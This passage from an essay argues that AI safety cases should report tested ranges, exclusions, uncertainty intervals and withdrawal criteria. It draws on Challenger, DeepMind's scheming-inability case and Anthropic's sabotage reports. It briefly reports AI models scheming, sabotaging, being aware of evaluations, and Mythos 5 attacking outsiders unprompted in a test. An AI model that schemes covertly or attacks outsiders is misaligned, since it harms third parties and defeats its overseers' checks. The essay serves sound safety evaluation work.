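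A developer could still choose a lenient threshold in advance. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. They note that neither the EU AI Act nor the main US and Chinese frameworks define acceptable risk as a number.

### When the tests stand in for something else

In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when DeepMind tested it for these abilities with proxy tasks.

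Six outside reviewers examined this case over three months. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

Whether a failed test gives moderate or weak support for safety depends on how a dangerous model would have scored. Suppose a harmless model fails the proxy tasks 95% of the time and a dangerous one fails them 5% of the time. A failure is then 19 times as likely from a harmless model, and someone who started with even odds would become 95% sure that the model was harmless. But if the tasks are a poor match for the ability, a dangerous model might fail them half the time. The same result would then leave that person only 66% sure.

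Barrett and colleagues considered giving numbers like these but decided against it because they thought the inputs were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the results would carry over to deployment. Those are good reasons not to give a single figure, but a range such as 66% to 95% would still have shown a decision-maker how much the estimate depended on one judgment about the tasks.

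The reviewers also could not tell which conditions the case covered. DeepMind said it applied to "internal deployment", but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the system included tools and long-term memory. DeepMind listed several possible flaws in its own argument but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the case to approve a release, so it may have been only a research exercise.

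### What developers report about untested conditions

Anthropic's reports are more explicit about their scope. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and stated the conditions under which its analysis would apply to a later model. It found that Opus 4.1 met them and Sonnet 4.5 did not. It also said it had left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release to make the analysis easier to apply to later models.

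Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on evaluation awareness and the realism of its tests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report separately assesses eight pathways to harm, from poisoned training data to sabotage of government decisions, and includes a section for other pathways. A reader would look in these parts of the reports for conditions that the tests missed.

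The conclusions are harder to use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarizes the claimed risk as "very low but not negligible". A NASA engineer could have used those words for 1 in 100, and a manager for 1 in 100,000. Most readers would have to guess which probability was closer, though METR had access to unredacted drafts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the Opus 4.6 report, METR found the evidence generally clear and suggested further analysis in some places.

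Anthropic's August 2026 report kept its "low" rating for the risk from automated AI research, although the model had saturated the best tests of that ability. It scored near the maximum, so the tests could not measure how much more it could do, and it was in effect beyond the tested range. The report also rated the risk from new chemical and biological weapons "low", but with "substantial uncertainty".

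These ratings come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content. The commentary also notes that the report gave offensive hacking no chapter or formal rating, even though the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 had influenced many parts of it. A reader who looked only at the ratings would have missed the risk behind the year's most prominent incidents.

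Reports also go out of date quickly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the August report covered events only up to July 15. A month's delay matters more when developers release new models every few months. Srivastava would therefore give each piece of evidence an expiry date.

Companies that build on these models need the same information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The company would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but the leading developers do not share their safety cases with customers. The paper also proposes that whoever approves a deployment should write down what they do not understand and whether it matters.

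### What an honest report would contain

The report should begin with the tested range, including combinations of conditions, because every later figure depends on it. It should then give the estimated share of deployment that falls outside that range. Even a small share can account for most of the upper bound on the failure rate, as when an untested 2% of use raised that bound 21-fold. Before release, a developer can estimate the share from trial customers' use or from requests to an older model.

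The safety case should also list the records the developer excluded, why each was excluded, and what the result would be if all of them had been failures. The flights missing from the Challenger chart show why this is needed. Exclusions can be reasonable, as when the Commission's table lacked damage data for boosters lost at sea, but readers can judge that only if the safety case mentions them.

Inside the tested range, the report should give an interval as well as an estimate, because 100 failures in 10,000 tests justify much more confidence in the estimated rate than 1 failure in 100. Outside the range, it should give estimates from several defensible models, because a single curve can hide most of the uncertainty. By splitting the variance in the O-ring example, Draper showed how to measure the part that comes from choosing a model. If the models agree, the choice matters less, although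 they may all share the same mistake.

The report should name the assumption that most affects the estimated failure probability. A developer can find it by changing each assumption in turn and comparing how much the estimate changes. Reviewers then know what to question, and the developer knows what to test next.

Finally, the report should say what the developer will monitor after release and what result would make the developer withdraw the system. A withdrawal condition does little if managers can set it aside. The National Research Council found that NASA waived an average of two of its own launch criteria per launch. The council recommended a list of criteria that nobody could waive.

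Before release, the developer should commit to a definition of failure and record its forecasts, then publish the forecasts' scores afterward. Feynman describes how NASA's engine program came to treat cracked turbine blades as a maintenance problem and count only a complete fracture as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed under the new definition.

### A statement for the coding agent

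Suppose the coding agent's developer set a limit of 8% before testing, because customers review every change and can undo it. Its statement could be short:

> The developer tested the agent on 1,000 English tasks of about five minutes or half an hour, using sealed copies of the code with no network connection. It excluded five half-hour runs because the test software crashed. In a sample of 500 requests from trial customers, 20% were for five-hour jobs with live tools (95% interval 17% to 24%), which the developer has not tested. For the tested kinds of task, weighted by how often customers request each, the developer estimates that the agent will leave the code broken 2.25% of the time (95% interval 0.7% to 5.3%). Four models give failure rates of 24%, 26%, 30% and nearly 100% for five-hour live jobs. All four assume that live tools create no new kinds of failure, and no test supports that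 assumption. The release therefore covers only the tested kinds of task. Staff will check the first 1,000 results. The developer expects about 22 failures and will suspend the agent if there are 60, or if it deletes anything outside its sealed copy.

The interval of 0.7% to 5.3% combines separate 97.5% intervals for the two task lengths, which hold together with at least 95% confidence. If all five excluded runs were failures by the agent, the estimate would rise to 3.9% and the upper end to about 7%. The tested tasks would still meet the 8% limit.

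The four estimates for five-hour jobs come, in order, from the logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the constant risk per half hour, the rate that rises in proportion to length, and the logistic curve in minutes.

With unrestricted release, five-hour live jobs would make up a fifth of use. Under the first three models, the overall failure rate would be between 6.6% and 7.8%, just under the limit. Under the fourth, it would be 21.8%. A developer who reported only one of the first three could have approved unrestricted release. Even under those three models, about one in four of the longest jobs would fail, which the overall rate doesn't show.

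The threshold of 60 failures in 1,000 tasks allows for random variation. The agent would almost never reach it if its true failure rate is 2.25%, but would reach it about 99% of the time if the rate is 8%. Having staff check every result avoids relying on customers to report failures.

The developer can also score the models on trial jobs with imitation tools. If 6 of 30 five-hour jobs failed, that result would rule out the model that predicted nearly 100%. It would barely distinguish the other three, because it would be only about twice as likely under a 24% failure rate as under a 30% one, but the developer doesn't need to distinguish them for this decision.

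### Do numbers give false precision?

Critics of quantified safety cases can point to NASA management's estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of shuttle failure. It looked scientific but had little evidence behind it, and it may have made people more confident than they would have been without a number. But if engineers and managers had described the risk only in words, both could have called the shuttle "very safe", and nobody would have noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

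The better remedy is to require developers to report the calculation along with the number. Srivastava's framework lets a developer give no estimate when there is no basis for one, as long as nobody treats the missing estimate as zero. The coding agent's developer could have written that the failure rate on five-hour live jobs was unknown and might be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

A more serious problem is that a range from several models can be too narrow, because all of them may omit the same danger. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time. They recommend adding an explicit margin for unrecognized or underestimated risks, much as project managers keep a reserve for unexpected costs.

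They find a similar gap for nuclear power. An influential study predicted one core-melt accident per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but by 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 years, four times the predicted rate. With only three accidents, the 95% interval for that factor is about 0.8 to 12. The evidence supports adding a margin but does not establish how large it should be for rockets or reactors, let alone for AI agents. A developer who adds a factor of five should present it as a judgment.

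### When a qualitative argument is enough

The Thiokol engineers' argument against launching was sound even though it contained no probability. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They think AI safety cases rely too heavily on tests at the end, and warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that merely confirms a decision to deploy.

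A good qualitative argument can justify caution or rule out a hazard. Lee and colleagues give the example that a system with no external network access cannot send out sensitive data. That follows if the system has no access, but in Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity tests, the models were told in their instructions that they had no network connection when they did. So even this argument needs an estimate of how often someone misconfigures the system, or a test that would catch the mistake.

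Qualitative arguments are also a poor way to compare risks. If the developer can fix only one of two problems, the deletion of files or the loss of passwords, it needs at least a rough idea of which is more likely and how much harm each would do. Similarly, the National Research Council pointed out that giving equal attention to every part on NASA's list of critical parts left managers with less time for the most dangerous ones.

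### Starting narrow and widening in stages

Wide intervals could also make release decisions harder. If the overall failure rate might be anywhere from 1.8% to 21.8%, a cautious manager may never release anything, and a busy one may ignore the interval. But the manager can decide separately about different uses. Almost all of the width comes from the five-hour live jobs, and blocking them leaves an interval narrow enough to act on.

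The developer can then widen the tested range. It might first run five-hour jobs offline and half-hour jobs with imitation tools, so that a rise in failures could be traced to one change. It would still have to test the two together, because long live jobs may fail in ways that neither condition produces alone. After that, it could offer long live jobs to a few customers who have working backups.

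Each stage needs a standard fixed in advance. If the limit on the failure rate for five-hour jobs is 10%, then 29 trials without a failure would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent is below it. If the true rate is 24%, the agent has less than one chance in 2,000 of passing, so these jobs would stay blocked until the developer improved it. This would delay customers who want long jobs but not those with short tasks.

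Releasing a system to fewer people does not make it safer for each of them. When a harm would be severe or irreversible and the evidence is incomplete, Srivastava's rules require a control that prevents that particular harm, not just a limit on scale. If an agent can permanently delete a customer's files, offering it to 1% of customers reduces the number of losses but not the risk to each customer who has it. Backups or a block on deletion would reduce that risk.

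Anthropic combined both approaches when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. Limiting access to trusted users reduces the risk of deliberate misuse but does less to prevent harm the model causes on its own. In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders without being asked to.

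Small stages are also unlikely to reveal rare failures such as a wiped directory. Before each expansion, the developer should calculate how many failures the zero-failure bound allows at the next scale. After 1,000 tasks without a wiped directory, the bound allows about 300 wiped directories in the next 100,000 tasks.

Each stage could also become an excuse for the next. In the shuttle's engine program, the original rule required two sample engines to run for twice the certified time without failing. Feynman describes how NASA later set a limit of 1,375 seconds for one set of turbine blades, although inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. Defenders of the limit could point to another engine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. A developer that widens an AI system's use in stages can make the same mistake if it can choose which results count after each stage is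 over.
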